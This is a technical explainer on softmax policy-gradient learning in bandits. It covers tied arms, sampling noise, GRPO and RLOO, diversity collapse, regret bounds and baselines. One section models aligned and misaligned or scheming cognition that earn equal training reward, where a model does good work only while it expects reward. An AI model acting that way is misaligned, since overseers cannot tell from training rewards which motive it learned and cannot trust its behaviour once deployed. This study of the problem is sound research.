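With rewards of 1, 1 and 0, the worse arm is failure and r* − V equals π(3), the probability of failing. As the policy stops failing, the growth of the lead slows too, so it helps to measure that growth against the fall in failures instead of against time. The softmax formula gives

d log π(3)/dt = −π(3) [(1 − π(3))² + π(1)² + π(2)²]

Dividing dL/dt by the size of this rate cancels the factor π(3). When failure is rare, each fall of one unit in log π(3) raises L by about

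(π(1) − π(2)) / (1 + π(1)² + π(2)²)

Near an even split, the denominator is 1.5 and π(1) − π(2) is about L/2, so L grows at a rate of L/3 per unit fall in the log of the failure probability. L is then proportional to the failure probability raised to the power −⅓, so a small lead grows tenfold when the failure probability falls a thousandfold. For example, if the successes split 51 to 49 when the policy fails 10% of the time, they split about 60 to 40 when it fails 0.01% of the time. Once one arm dominates, the growth rate of L approaches ½, and the probability of the other good arm shrinks in proportion to the square root of the failure probability.

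A larger head start has a visible effect much sooner. The table shows learning under the exact gradient when one good arm starts out 1.5 times as likely as the other.

| Failure | Leading good arm | Other good arm | Ratio | Training time t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 2.8 | 11 |
| 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.13 | 6.7 | 66 |
| 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 550 |

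A developer who stops training at a failure rate of 10% still gets about a quarter of the successes from the second arm. Reducing that arm to 5% takes fifty times as long and raises the average reward by less than 0.1.

Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the growth continues for any number of arms, using the quantities v(a) = exp(−θ(a)). Since π(a) equals 1/(v(a)Z), where Z is the sum in the denominator of the softmax formula, the gradient gives

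dv(a)/dt = −(r(a) − V)/Z

The right-hand side depends on the arm only through its reward. Two arms with equal rewards therefore keep a constant difference c = v(2) − v(1), and their ratio is

π(1)/π(2) = v(2)/v(1) = 1 + c/v(1)

The ratio rises because v(1) falls. Barzdukas and colleagues leave open whether it rises without limit or levels off with the good arms sharing the probability. Their proof shows that the logits of the worse arms fall without limit. For separate logits, the updates sum to zero, so the sum of the good arms' logits must rise without limit. With two good arms, v(2) never drops below c, so θ(2) cannot rise without limit and θ(1) must. The ratio therefore grows without limit, and under the exact gradient all the probability ends up on whichever top arm started ahead. The table gives an idea of how far away this outcome is.

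### How sampling breaks a tie

From a perfectly even start, the exact gradient preserves the tie for ever. A learner that samples its answers does not, because a finite group rarely contains the two good arms in equal numbers. Suppose an RLOO group of K answers has m failures, n₁ answers from arm 1 and n₂ from arm 2. Each good answer then has an advantage of m/(K − 1), and the update changes L by

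η m (n₁ − n₂) / (K(K − 1))

In a group of eight with four failures, three answers from arm 1 and one from arm 2, L rises by 0.14η. The next group is then sampled from a policy that slightly favours arm 1, and the feedback described above begins. If there are no failures, m is zero and L stays the same, however uneven the group is.

Geodesic simulated this with RLOO, starting every run with the two good arms equally likely. One setting used large groups, a low learning rate and many steps; the other used small groups, a high learning rate and fewer steps. Geodesic plotted twenty runs for each setting and the distribution of end points between the two good arms. The end points spread more widely in the second setting, where each update follows the exact gradient less closely. In both settings, runs that moved towards one good arm early tended to keep moving towards it.

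For small steps, the spread of L follows from the formula for its change, by adding up the noise from each update and the growth of that noise in later updates. A run that starts with probability 0.70 on failure and 0.15 on each good arm takes about 750 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 to bring failure down to 0.01. The standard deviation of L is then about 0.48 with groups of eight and 0.16 with groups of 64. A run one standard deviation from equal shares therefore splits its successes about 62 to 38 in the first case and 54 to 46 in the second. Dividing the learning rate by ten cuts the spread to about a third but requires ten times as many steps.

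So a developer who trains the same model twice may get two different mixes of methods with nearly the same reward. Most such runs would end up lopsided but still use both methods.

### Many good arms and one bad arm

*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, April 2025) uses a larger bandit of this kind to explain why reasoning models lose variety during training. The bandit has K good arms, which earn 1 and stand for successful strategies, and one bad arm, which earns 0. The paper states a theorem that with a small enough learning rate and no KL penalty, both REINFORCE and GRPO will, with probability 1, end up with all the policy's probability on a single good arm.

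Their REINFORCE has no baseline, which matters once failures are gone. With two good arms left, drawing arm 1 raises L by 2η(1 − π(1)) and drawing arm 2 lowers it by 2ηπ(1). Weighted by the probability of each draw, these changes cancel, so the expected change in L is zero, but every draw still moves it. As π(1) approaches 1, the policy rarely draws arm 2 and can stay nearly certain of arm 1 for a very long time.

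Strictly speaking, though, the probability does not stay on one arm forever, because a walk with bounded steps and no average drift cannot run off to one side for good. The other arm eventually regains probability. The published proof does not account for this. If u is the amount by which the leader's lead grows in one update, the proof derives a lower bound on the average of exp(u) and then uses it as an upper bound on the average of exp(−u), which does not follow. A weaker form of the practical conclusion still holds. Late in a long run, one good arm almost always has nearly all the probability, but which arm it is can change.

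GRPO behaves differently because a group with no failures produces no update. The proof requires some minimum random movement at every step, but its bound for GRPO includes only groups with both successes and failures, which become rare as the policy improves. The theorem therefore doesn't show how long the collapse takes, and a GRPO run can stop with several good arms still in use. *G²RPO*, a 2026 conference paper, also finds that GRPO makes correct strategies compete until one dominates, and proposes extra credit for those a model underuses.

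Dang and colleagues proved a second result for REINFORCE with a KL penalty that ties the policy to its starting point π₀. If training converges, the good arms keep the proportions they started with. This is easy to check, since the policy that maximises V − β KL(π‖π₀) has

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β)

and arms with equal rewards are multiplied by the same factor. With β = 0.1 and the starting policy from the table, failure falls from 0.70 to about 0.0001 while the good arms keep their ratio of 3 to 2. The penalty undoes the amplification, but it cannot bring back a strategy that earlier training had already made rare. For that reason Dang and colleagues stress the importance of starting reinforcement learning from a varied policy.

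### From one strategy to falling pass@k

Losing good arms does not lower pass@k in this bandit. Every good arm is correct, so pass@k is 1 − π(3)^k, which rises as failures become rarer. Pass@k can fall only if the strategies perform differently on other problems.

Suppose two methods work equally well on the training problems, but each solves a different half of new problems. A model that uses both equally often has a success probability of 0.5 on every new problem and a pass@4 of 0.94. A model that has collapsed onto one method always succeeds on half the new problems and never on the rest. Its average pass@1 is also 0.5, but its pass@4 is no higher, because every attempt uses the same method.

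Dang and colleagues express this as a bound. If b is the average failure probability across problems and s² is the variance of the success probability between them, then

average pass@k ≤ 1 − (b² + s²)^(k/2)

for k of at least 2, with equality at k = 2. In the example b is 0.5 for both models, while s² rises from 0 to 0.25 when the model collapses. A fall in b can therefore improve pass@1 while a larger rise in s² lowers pass@k.

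Their measurements come mainly from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate worked solutions and usually precedes reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and sampled 100 solutions to each test problem in GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. As SFT went on, the solutions converged on one line of reasoning as well as one answer, and the probability of solving each problem moved towards 0 or 1. In a reinforcement learning test with PPO on Qwen-2.5-0.5B, pass@1 kept improving, but pass@k could fall for larger k. The bandit model was meant to explain this pattern, but the pattern does not establish that competition between equally good strategies caused it. SFT also narrows a model by making it overconfident, and it involves no rewards.

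The proposed remedy, WiSE-FT, averages the weights of an early and a late SFT checkpoint, usually equally. The late checkpoint has better pass@1 and the early one has better pass@k, but the averaged model often beat both checkpoints on both measures. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the averaged Gemma model did 5% to 7% better than the final SFT model when a reward model or a majority vote chose among its samples. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more probable, also increased variety but lowered average accuracy.

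The averaged models were also better starting points for GRPO. They reached a higher pass@1 with less data than the final SFT checkpoint, and they also beat early checkpoints. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuned on a broader reasoning dataset and tested on a 2024 mathematics competition, pass@k merely grew more slowly during SFT, and averaging improved both pass@1 and pass@k. That test had only 30 questions. The bandit model is consistent with the advantage of a varied start, but it doesn't explain why averaging two networks' weights should keep the accuracy of one and the variety of the other.

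### Whole policies as arms

An arm can also stand for a complete way of behaving. Barzdukas and colleagues consider a model that picks one of N fixed policies for each answer, with probabilities w(1), …, w(N) given by a softmax over N logits. If r(i) is the average reward of policy i on the training tasks, the average reward of the mixture is Σ_i w(i) r(i), so training the logits is the same bandit problem. By their theorem, every policy with less than the top average reward loses its probability, and among policies that tie for the top, any initial lead in probability grows.

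To test the idea on a language model, they trained one to behave approximately like such a mixture. They took multiple-choice science questions from the ARC-Easy benchmark and put one of two labels, "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", in front of each. One policy, Alice, answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B. The other, Bob, does the reverse. Each answer begins with the name of the policy that produced it. They made 1,500 transcripts from 375 questions, covering both policies and both labels, and fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on them. The fine-tuned model used each name about half the time.

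Next they trained the model with GRPO on 480 questions, all with label A, and rewarded only correct answers. Across five random seeds, the share of Alice answers rose to nearly 1. On the same underlying questions, accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under label A and fell from 0.40 to 0 under label B. The original Gemma model had scored 0.65, so training had left most of its ability intact and changed which policy it used. Training under label B instead produced the opposite result.

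This experiment tests whether training selects the policy with the higher reward, not whether an initial lead grows when two policies earn equal rewards. Under label A, the Alice policy earns a reward and the Bob policy earns nothing, so only the first part of the theorem applies. The two policies also started with nearly equal shares.

That first part held up well in variations. Qwen2.5 1.5B, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 27B also dropped to zero accuracy on the label left out of training, and Gemma 3 27B rose from 46% to 92% on the other. Gemma 1B's accuracy had risen only modestly, even though the share of Alice answers had doubled, because Barzdukas and colleagues tested it by taking the most probable token at every step, which exaggerates small imbalances in the original mixture. In preliminary runs with ordinary sampling, accuracy doubled from 0.30 to 0.60.

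They also replaced the names with the language of the model's reasoning. One policy reasoned in English and answered correctly only under label A, and the other reasoned in Chinese and answered correctly only under label B. After training on B questions, the share of Chinese reasoning on A questions rose from 40% to 95%, and accuracy on A questions fell from 55% to 11%. The reward never depended directly on the language. Chinese spread because it came with correct answers during training, so this is also a case of selection.

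Two policies do earn equal rewards in another experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues. Each question carried a year, and the fine-tuning data mixed three policies, which answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. Their shares of the data were 80%, 15% and 5%, respectively. The model was then trained on questions from 2025, which the 2025 and 2026 policies both answered correctly, so they earned the same reward. Afterwards the model used the 2025 policy 81% of the time, which leaves at most 19% for the 2026 policy. The ratio between them therefore rose from 3 to 1 in the data to at least about 4.3 to 1.

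This is only weak evidence of amplification. Those shares again come from always taking the most probable token, which inflates the share of whichever policy is ahead. In the bandit with separate logits, the ratio would have passed 17 to 1 by the time the 2024 policy had fallen to 5%. The experiment was not designed to compare the tied policies, and its results cannot distinguish strong amplification from none.

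### Motives that earn the same reward

The equal-reward bandit is relevant to AI safety because a grader usually sees what a model does but not why. Geodesic's simplest example is a model that completes a coding task either while "feeling happy" or while "feeling distressed". If both states produce equally good code, they earn the same reward, and training can concentrate probability on whichever state was more common at the start.

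In the fuller version, the arms are patterns of thought inside the model, each with its own chance of completing the task. Geodesic uses three:

- ineffective cognition, which mostly fails, both in training and outside it;
- aligned cognition, which mostly succeeds in both;
- misaligned cognition, which succeeds as often as the aligned pattern in training but mostly fails outside it.

With the misaligned pattern, the model could do good work only to get a high reward, and stop when it no longer expects one. The effective reward of each pattern is the average reward of the actions it leads to during training. By construction, the aligned and misaligned patterns have the same effective reward, so the equations are the same as for two tied arms and a worse one.

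Geodesic ran the exact gradient from three starting points. All three had mostly ineffective cognition, but they differed in how the rest was split between aligned and misaligned cognition. The runs were indistinguishable in training, but only the one that began with more aligned than misaligned cognition did well outside it.

Swapping the starting shares of the aligned and misaligned patterns reverses their roles but leaves the reward curve the same at every step. A developer who sees only the training rewards therefore can't tell which pattern the model ended up with. Suppose ineffective cognition starts at 0.70, as in the table above, and each effective pattern always succeeds in training. If the aligned pattern starts at 0.18 and the misaligned one at 0.12, then by the time training failures reach 0.1%, the model acts from aligned cognition 95% of the time. If the two starting shares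 are swapped, it does so 5% of the time.

How worrying this is depends on whether the tie is exact. If misaligned cognition led to slightly more failures in training, it would eventually decline even from a large head start. If it earned slightly more reward, starting out well aligned would protect the model only for a time, as in the hacking example. Geodesic raises the first possibility for a model that pretends to be aligned. A scheming motive sometimes leads the model to drop the pretence, so an honest motive might explain the rewarded behaviour better and gain on the scheming one. The toy model also assumes that training changes only how often each pattern is active. In a real network, an update can alter or blend the patterns themselves.

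Geodesic's caveat that its toy models are not proof applies here too. One experiment it proposes would directly test whether reinforcement learning makes a common trait more common when the trait has no effect on the reward. A researcher would fine-tune a model on a task so that some fraction of its answers show such a trait, such as calling software bugs "goblins" in its reasoning, and then run reinforcement learning from several different starting fractions.

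## Learning from a few samples

The exact gradient includes every arm's contribution at every step, however rare the arm is. A learner that samples gets information only about the arms it draws, from one or a few noisy rewards. Its updates still match the exact gradient on average, but in any one run, early luck affects which arms it draws later.

### Groups that miss an arm

If an arm has probability π, a group of K independent samples contains no answer from it with probability (1 − π)^K. For π = 0.05, this is 66% with 8 samples and 3.8% with 64. In the hacking example, where hacking starts at 0.05, about two-thirds of groups of 8 contain no hack.

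The advantages in an RLOO group sum to zero, so the terms that involve π(a) cancel, and an arm's logit changes by η/K times the sum of the advantages of its own answers. If the group contains no answers from an arm, that arm's logit stays the same while the others move. For example, suppose a group of eight contains two faithful successes, six failures and no hacks. Each success has an advantage of 0.86, so the logit for faithful work rises by 0.21η while the logit for hacking stays the same.

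At the start of that example, the exact push on hacking was 0.0375. Two thirds of the groups of eight contain no hack and contribute nothing, so the rest must contribute 0.11 on average. Groups of 64 that contain a hack contribute 0.039 on average. Small groups therefore move a rare arm in occasional jumps, while large groups move it a little almost every time.

A group also produces no update if all K of its answers get the same grade. If grades are 1 or 0 and each answer succeeds with probability p, this happens with probability p^K + (1 − p)^K.

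| Success probability | Groups of 8 without an update | Groups of 64 without an update |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99% | 94% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 53% |
| 0.05 | 66% | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 66% | 3.8% |

Generating these groups takes as much compute as generating any others. If the model solves a prompt one time in a thousand, a developer using groups of eight generates about 125 groups per update. Whether the model ever learns to solve that prompt can depend on how early in the run it first succeeds.

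### An unlucky start

Luck also matters for arms that the learner draws often at the start. For example, a learner might choose between two arms, drawing one per round without a baseline. The better arm gives +1 with probability 0.55 and −1 with probability 0.45, so its average reward is 0.1. The other arm always gives 0, so drawing it changes nothing. Drawing the better arm for a reward of R changes z, the difference between the two logits, by 2η(1 − π)R. The table shows a losing streak at a learning rate of 0.5.

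| Losses in a row | Chance of such a start | Probability of the better arm | Average wait for its next draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0.50 | 2 rounds |
| 1 | 45% | 0.38 | 2.6 rounds |
| 2 | 20% | 0.25 | 4.1 rounds |
| 3 | 9% | 0.13 | 7.5 rounds |
| 4 | 4% | 0.06 | 17 rounds |
| 5 | 1.8% | 0.025 | 41 rounds |

Five losses are still very weak evidence against the better arm, but after them the learner takes 41 rounds on average to draw that arm again. The learner recovers sooner from a lucky streak, because it keeps drawing the lucky arm and soon sees its ordinary rewards. At a learning rate of 0.05, the same five losses reduce the better arm's probability only to 0.43.

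Bandit theory measures such mistakes by regret, the total reward a learner loses over T rounds by not always choosing the best arm. Each round adds the gap of the arm drawn. A learner that stays at even odds between two arms with a gap of 0.1 loses 0.05 per round on average, so its regret grows linearly. If the shortfall declines as 1/t, as it does with the exact gradient, regret grows in proportion to log T, and the learner loses as much from round 1,000 to 10,000 as from round 10,000 to 100,000. Lai and Robbins proved that no algorithm that does well on every bandit can have regret that grows more slowly than log T.

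For two arms, a learning rate about equal to the gap separates the good cases from the bad ones, as Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025) proved in *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?* They assumed rewards between −1 and 1. If η is slightly below Δ, expected regret is at most

log(1 + 4ηΔT)/(2η) + a constant

With a gap of 0.1, a learning rate of 0.05 and 20,000 rounds, the full bound on regret is about 81, while choosing at random would give a regret of 1,000. If the learning rate η is above a threshold very close to the gap Δ (0.1003 for a gap of 0.1), there are bandits on which regret grows roughly as T^(1 − Δ/η) or faster. This rate is √T when η is twice the gap and T^0.8 when η is five times the gap. The proof uses a longer version of the losing streak above. Once the better arm's probability has fallen below 1/(2T), the learner is more likely than not to finish the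 run without drawing that arm again.

A developer who wants logarithmic regret from a constant learning rate therefore has to know roughly how large the gap is. If the gap is unknown, Baudry and colleagues suggest a rate of √(log T / T), which for two arms keeps regret to the order of √(T log T).

They also simulated 10,000 runs for each of four learning rates. The gap was again 0.1, but now each arm paid either +1 or −1. A run counts as failed in the table if it lost more than random choice would have lost on average. Baudry and colleagues conjecture that on hard bandits the average of (1 − π)² falls as t^(−Δ/η). If the share of failed runs falls at the same rate, then quadrupling the number of rounds should divide it by 4^(Δ/η), which gives the last column.

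| Learning rate | Failed after 5,000 rounds | Failed after 20,000 rounds | Predicted from the 5,000-round figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δ/2 | 0.7% | 0.06% | 0.04% |
| Δ | 2.3% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| 2Δ | 7.6% | 3.6% | 3.8% |
| 5Δ | 19.9% | 15.5% | 15.1% |

The prediction fits well. At half the gap, nearly all the failed runs recover between the two counts, but at five times the gap, most do not.

With more arms, the learning rate has to be smaller still. The random change in the best arm's logit has the same distribution whether that arm faces one alternative or nine identical ones, so a learner with ten arms commits as quickly as a learner with two but has tried each alternative less often by then. Baudry and colleagues proved that the safe rate must shrink at least in proportion to 1/K, and they conjecture that the critical value is near 2Δ/K. In a ten-armed test, the best arm paid 0.1 on average,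 a second arm always paid 0 and the other eight always paid −1. Average regret grew logarithmically only at the two lowest rates, 0.01 and 0.02. At 0.5, about 30% of the runs failed. The final regrets formed two separate clusters, one for runs that had found the best arm and one for runs that had not.

### Two good arms among many bad ones

*A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) studies a bandit similar to that ten-armed test and shows that ordinary noise is enough to make the policy select the wrong arm, even without an unusual losing streak. In this bandit, the best arm earns 1 on average, the second earns 1 − Δ with Δ close to zero, and all the others earn 0. Rewards from the two good arms have a standard deviation of 1. All logits start at 0, and there is no baseline. A comparable case for a language model would be a hard prompt with two almost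 equally reliable solution methods and many that fail.

Lattimore studies the algorithm in continuous time, where each logit follows a smooth average drift plus random noise. As with tied arms, let L = θ(1) − θ(2) be the lead of the best arm over the second. Its drift is

η [π(2)Δ + (π(1) − π(2)) (r(1) − V)]

The first term comes from the difference between the arms and always favours the best one. The second favours whichever arm is ahead, through the same feedback that enlarges a head start between tied arms. While bad arms still dominate, r(1) − V is close to 1, so the drift turns against the best arm as soon as the second arm is more probable by a relative margin of Δ. If Δ is 0.002, this happens when the best arm has probability 0.1000 and the second arm has probability 0.1003.

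To find out how often this happens, Lattimore measures time on a clock s that runs at the rate ηB(1 − B), where B is the combined probability of the bad arms. On this clock the sum of the two good logits rises by about 1 per unit of time. As long as L is small, it follows

dL ≈ (Δ + L/2) ds + √η dW

where dW stands for independent normal noise with variance ds. Because of the term L/2, anything added to the lead at time u has grown by a factor of exp((s − u)/2) by time s. Adding up the contributions of the real difference gives an average lead of 2Δ(exp(s/2) − 1). Adding up the noise in the same way gives a variance of η(exp(s) − 1). The lead is approximately normal with this mean and variance.

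Both the mean and the standard deviation end up growing in proportion to exp(s/2), so their ratio settles at 2Δ/√η. The second arm is ahead if L is negative, and the probability of that approaches

Φ(−2Δ/√η)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. Further sampling doesn't reduce this probability, because the feedback magnifies the early noise as much as it magnifies the early signal.

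| Learning rate, with Δ = 0.002 | 2Δ/√η | Chance that the wrong arm wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 48% |
| 0.002 (equal to Δ) | 0.09 | 46% |
| 0.0001 | 0.4 | 34% |
| 0.000016 | 1 | 16% |
| 0.000004 (equal to Δ²) | 2 | 2% |

A learning rate equal to the gap Δ is about the safe limit with two arms, but here it makes the outcome little better than a coin toss. The rate has to be on the order of Δ² to keep the risk low. Even with a gap of 0.05, a learning rate of 0.01 gives the wrong arm a 16% chance.

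The table slightly understates the risk for the ordinary algorithm. Lattimore's equation includes only the noise in the rewards, but each update also depends on which arm the learner draws. For good arms with an average reward near 1 and a standard deviation of 1, this second source of noise doubles the variance without a baseline, raising the 2% in the last row to about 8%. Averaging each update over K samples lowers the risk because it divides the variance by K. With K = 64, the 48% in the first row falls to about 37%.

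Once one good arm is clearly ahead, the pull in its favour stops growing and L moves steadily in one direction. The leader's logit then rises at about the same rate as s, while the other good arm's logit stays near its starting value of 0. By the time the bad arms have nearly disappeared, one good arm has almost all the probability, which Lattimore describes as the dynamics having effectively picked a winner. The two good arms are then left in a two-armed problem, and the better one may be very rare. If the best arm has a probability of 0.001 and the gap is 0.002, the exact-gradient formula gives a time of 253,000 for its probability to equal the other arm's. At a learning rate of 0.01, that is about 25 million steps.

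Lattimore proved that this outcome is costly. If the number of arms is at least a constant times log(n/Δ), where n is the number of rounds, and η lies between a constant times Δ² and a constant divided by the number of arms, then expected regret grows in proportion to nΔ. He also proved a bound in the other direction. With k arms and

η ≤ Δ²/(8 log(2n²))

regret is at most of the order of k log(k) log(n)/η. For a gap of 0.002 and a million rounds, this allows a learning rate of about 0.000000018. At that rate a million updates would, on average, move no logit by more than 0.02, so the learner would hardly have begun to learn. The safe rate is useful only over far longer horizons.

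In a follow-up, *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, Lattimore (2026) proved a similar upper bound for the ordinary step-by-step algorithm with rewards between 0 and 1. The bound allows a learning rate of order Δ²/(Δ_max log(nk)), where Δ is the smallest gap and Δ_max the largest. If all the wrong arms are equally bad, the two gaps are equal and the rate can be of order Δ/log(nk). The very small rates are necessary when one wrong arm is nearly as good as the best arm and others are much worse.

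The linear lower bound applies only to the continuous-time version. Lattimore believes this version approximates the ordinary algorithm well, but has not proved it. To check, he ran the ordinary algorithm on the same bandit with Δ = 0.002, plotted 40 runs at six learning rates, and saw the same behaviour. The effect was weaker with only three arms, and he doubts that the lower bound holds there.

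The formulas for tied arms suggest why. With m equally bad arms, a small lead grows in proportion to the failure probability raised to the power −m/(m + 2), which is −⅓ for a single bad arm. A thousandfold fall in failures therefore enlarges a small lead 10 times with one bad arm, 250 times with eight, and about 870 times with 98. A single bad arm takes the whole downward push, so its probability falls quickly. If many bad arms share that push, each of their logits falls slowly. The good logits then have to rise much further before failure becomes rare, and the lead grows throughout that rise.

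Choosing the worse of these two arms loses only 0.002 reward per draw. But the choice matters if the arms also differ in some way that the reward doesn't capture, as in the examples of motives that earn the same reward. Chance can decide between two motives even when the better one earns slightly more reward, because that advantage may be too small to overcome the noise.

### Convergence in the limit

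Several theorems nevertheless guarantee that the best arm wins in the end. In 2023, Mei and colleagues proved that the sampled learner converges to the best arm with probability 1, provided that no two arms tie and the constant learning rate is as small as

η = Δ²/(40 K^1.5 R³)

where Δ is the smallest gap between any two arms and R is the largest possible size of a reward. A constant learning rate normally causes trouble late in training, because the noise persists after the gradient has become small. With a softmax policy the noise fades too. For two arms and rewards of 1, the average squared size of the sampled gradient is 2π(1 − π), which falls from 0.5 at even odds to 0.02 when one arm has probability 0.99. Drawing the common arm then hardly changes the logits, and the learner seldom draws the rare one.

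They also derived a shortfall of order 1/t, but like the exact-gradient bound, this result is weak if the probability of choosing the best arm becomes very small. In their ten-armed simulations, runs in which the best arm started with probability 0.03 or 0.02 went through long plateaus before converging. According to Lattimore's follow-up paper, Baudry and colleagues found a small problem in the proof of logarithmic regret, and correcting it probably leaves a bound that is a power of log T.

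*Small steps no more* extends the convergence result to any constant learning rate, however large, again assuming no ties. The proof first shows that the learner cannot keep drawing one arm forever. Suppose it keeps drawing an arm with reward r. Each draw raises that arm's logit by an amount proportional to 1 − π, which shrinks as the arm's probability π grows. With two arms, the probability of the other arm after t such draws is still about 1/(2ηrt). The sum of these probabilities over all later rounds is infinite, so the learner will eventually draw the other arm.

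With more than two arms, the proof must also rule out the learner alternating forever between two bad ones. Suppose the learner drew the best arm only finitely often. The best arm's logit would then stay bounded. Among the arms drawn infinitely often, the worst would eventually be below the policy's average, so its logit would be bounded above. The ratio between the probabilities of these two arms would then stay bounded, which is impossible if one is drawn infinitely often and the other only finitely often. So the learner draws the best arm infinitely often. The proof then shows, starting from the worst, that the probability of every other arm drawn infinitely often tends to zero.

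The paper tests this with four arms whose average rewards are 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4. The rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1, and each learning rate is tested in ten runs of a million rounds. The 2023 theorem would have limited the rate to about 0.00007. The last column below gives a rough two-armed calculation for a learner stuck on the arm with an average reward of 0.05. The formula above gives a chance of 10^(−1/(2ηr)) that the learner draws no other arm between round t and round 10t.

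| Learning rate | Runs still stuck after a million rounds | Chance of staying stuck for a tenfold increase in rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 10 | about 0% |
| 10 | 0 of 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 1 of 10 | 79% |
| 1,000 | 3 of 10 | 98% |

The runs that did find the best arm finished faster at high rates. Their remaining shortfall was of the order of e^−14 at a rate of 1, e^−20 at 100 and e^−200 at 1,000. *Small steps no more* leaves open why large rates lead to longer plateaus. The two-armed calculation suggests that this is partly because a large rate quickly makes the alternatives so rare that the learner almost never draws them. It also suggests that a single draw of the best arm can end a plateau. At a rate of 100, a draw with a reward of 0.2 shifts the difference between the two logits by 40, enough to reverse the policy at once. One run at that rate did recover after a long plateau. The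 paper proposes raising the learning rate during a run, which would keep the early updates small and still allow fast convergence later.

### Why certain convergence can come too late

"With probability 1" means that every run, apart from a set with total probability zero, finds the best arm at some finite time, with no limit on how long that takes. Regret is an average over runs up to a fixed round, so a few slow runs can dominate it. In the two-armed simulations at five times the gap, the share of failed runs fell toward zero roughly as T^−0.2, as the theorem requires. But each failed run loses an amount proportional to T, so average regret still grows as T^0.8.

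Jia and Ouyang (2026), in *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits in Diffusion Environment*, proved convergence and regret results for Lattimore's continuous-time model. Without ties, the learner converges at any constant learning rate. For rewards with a variance of 1, expected regret is logarithmic if the rate is below 2Δ/K, the value Baudry and colleagues had conjectured. Jia and Ouyang note that convergence at higher rates does not imply logarithmic expected regret, because rare runs with large regret can raise the average.

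Jia and Ouyang's regret bound is compatible with Lattimore's because the two apply over different stretches of time, even though the learning rates they cover overlap. With a gap of 0.002 and 20 arms, Jia and Ouyang's bound covers learning rates up to 0.0002, or 50Δ², which is in the range where Lattimore finds linear regret. Lattimore's lower bound needs a number of arms that grows with log(n/Δ), so for a given number of arms it holds only up to a horizon that is exponential in that number. Jia and Ouyang's bound holds at every horizon, but it contains an additive constant that is also exponential in the number of arms. For 20 arms with Lattimore's gaps and a learning rate of 0.0001, that constant is about 10^62, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for any run a developer could complete.

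Whether a learner gets locked in therefore depends on the training budget. If it would need 25 million steps to leave the wrong arm and the developer stops after 10,000, the result is the same as if it could never leave. These formulas don't directly give the chance of lock-in for a language model, because the developer sets the learning rate for the network's weights, while η in the bandit measures how far one reward moves the logits of whole answers. Estimating η for a language model would require recording how much an update changes the log-probabilities of competing answers to the same prompt.

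## How the baseline changes the outcome

A baseline does not change the average update, but it does change the update from each individual draw. Each update changes the policy from which the learner draws next, so two learners with the same average update can end up concentrating probability on different arms.

### One draw from two arms

Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other 0.7, both start with probability ½, and the learning rate is 1. Let z again be the logit of the better arm minus the logit of the worse one. The table shows the effect of a single draw with no baseline and with a baseline of 0.85.

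| Baseline | Arm drawn | Change in z | Probability of the worse arm afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Better | +1.00 | 0.269 |
| 0 | Worse | −0.70 | 0.668 |
| 0.85 | Better | +0.15 | 0.463 |
| 0.85 | Worse | +0.15 | 0.463 |

The learner draws each arm half the time, so the average change in z without a baseline is ½ × 1 − ½ × 0.7 = 0.15. The average is the same with the baseline, and it equals the exact gradient. But without a baseline, the learner reinforces whichever arm it draws, because both rewards are positive. About 25% of runs then begin with three draws of the worse arm, after which the better arm has a probability of 0.18. With the baseline, 10% of runs begin with those three draws, and the better arm then has a probability of 0.62.

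In this example the baseline of 0.85 removes all the variance, so lower variance could explain the difference. Comparing two baselines with equal variance separates this effect from any other effect of the baseline. If the better arm's probability has fallen to 0.1, variance is lowest at a baseline of 0.97 and is equal at baselines ½ below and ½ above that, which are 0.47 and 1.47.

| Baseline | Change in z if the worse arm comes up (90%) | Change in z if the better arm comes up (10%) | Average | Variance |
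|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | −0.046 | +0.954 | 0.054 | 0.09 |
| 1.47 | +0.154 | −0.846 | 0.054 | 0.09 |

With the low baseline, the better arm's probability falls slightly on nine draws out of ten, and only the tenth draw makes up the loss. With the high baseline, its probability rises on nine draws out of ten and occasionally falls. The updates have the same mean and variance under both baselines and differ only in skew.

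### Committal and non-committal baselines

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, tested this effect on three arms that always pay 1, 0.7 and 0. They used a sampled version of the natural gradient. After drawing arm a, the learner adds

η (r(a) − b)/π(a)

to θ(a) and leaves the other logits alone. The learning rate was 0.025 and the starting logits were 0, 3 and 5, so the best arm began with a probability of only 0.006, the middle arm with 0.12 and the worst with 0.88. At every step they computed the minimum-variance baseline for the current policy. They compared it with baselines ½ above and ½ below it, and with the policy's average reward V.

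Chung and colleagues plotted fifteen runs for each baseline as paths across a triangle whose corners represent the three arms. With the low baseline, the paths quickly reached a corner, and some ended at the wrong arm, which has a reward of 0.7. With the high baseline, every path reached the best arm and stayed fairly close to the path of the exact gradient. The minimum-variance baseline gave results between these two, and some of its runs also ended at the wrong arm. With V as the baseline, all runs reached the best arm, but learning was so slow in a second set of forty runs that the researchers trained them for twice as many steps.

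Chung and colleagues call the learner's behaviour committal when the baseline is low and non-committal when it is high. With a low baseline, most rewards exceed the baseline, so the learner raises the probability of the arm it has just drawn, good or bad, and soon draws it again. With a high baseline, most draws lower the probability of the arm drawn, so the policy keeps its entropy for longer. The results also depended on the starting policy. When all arms started with equal probability, the minimum-variance baseline and V both did very well, while some runs with the low baseline still missed the best arm.

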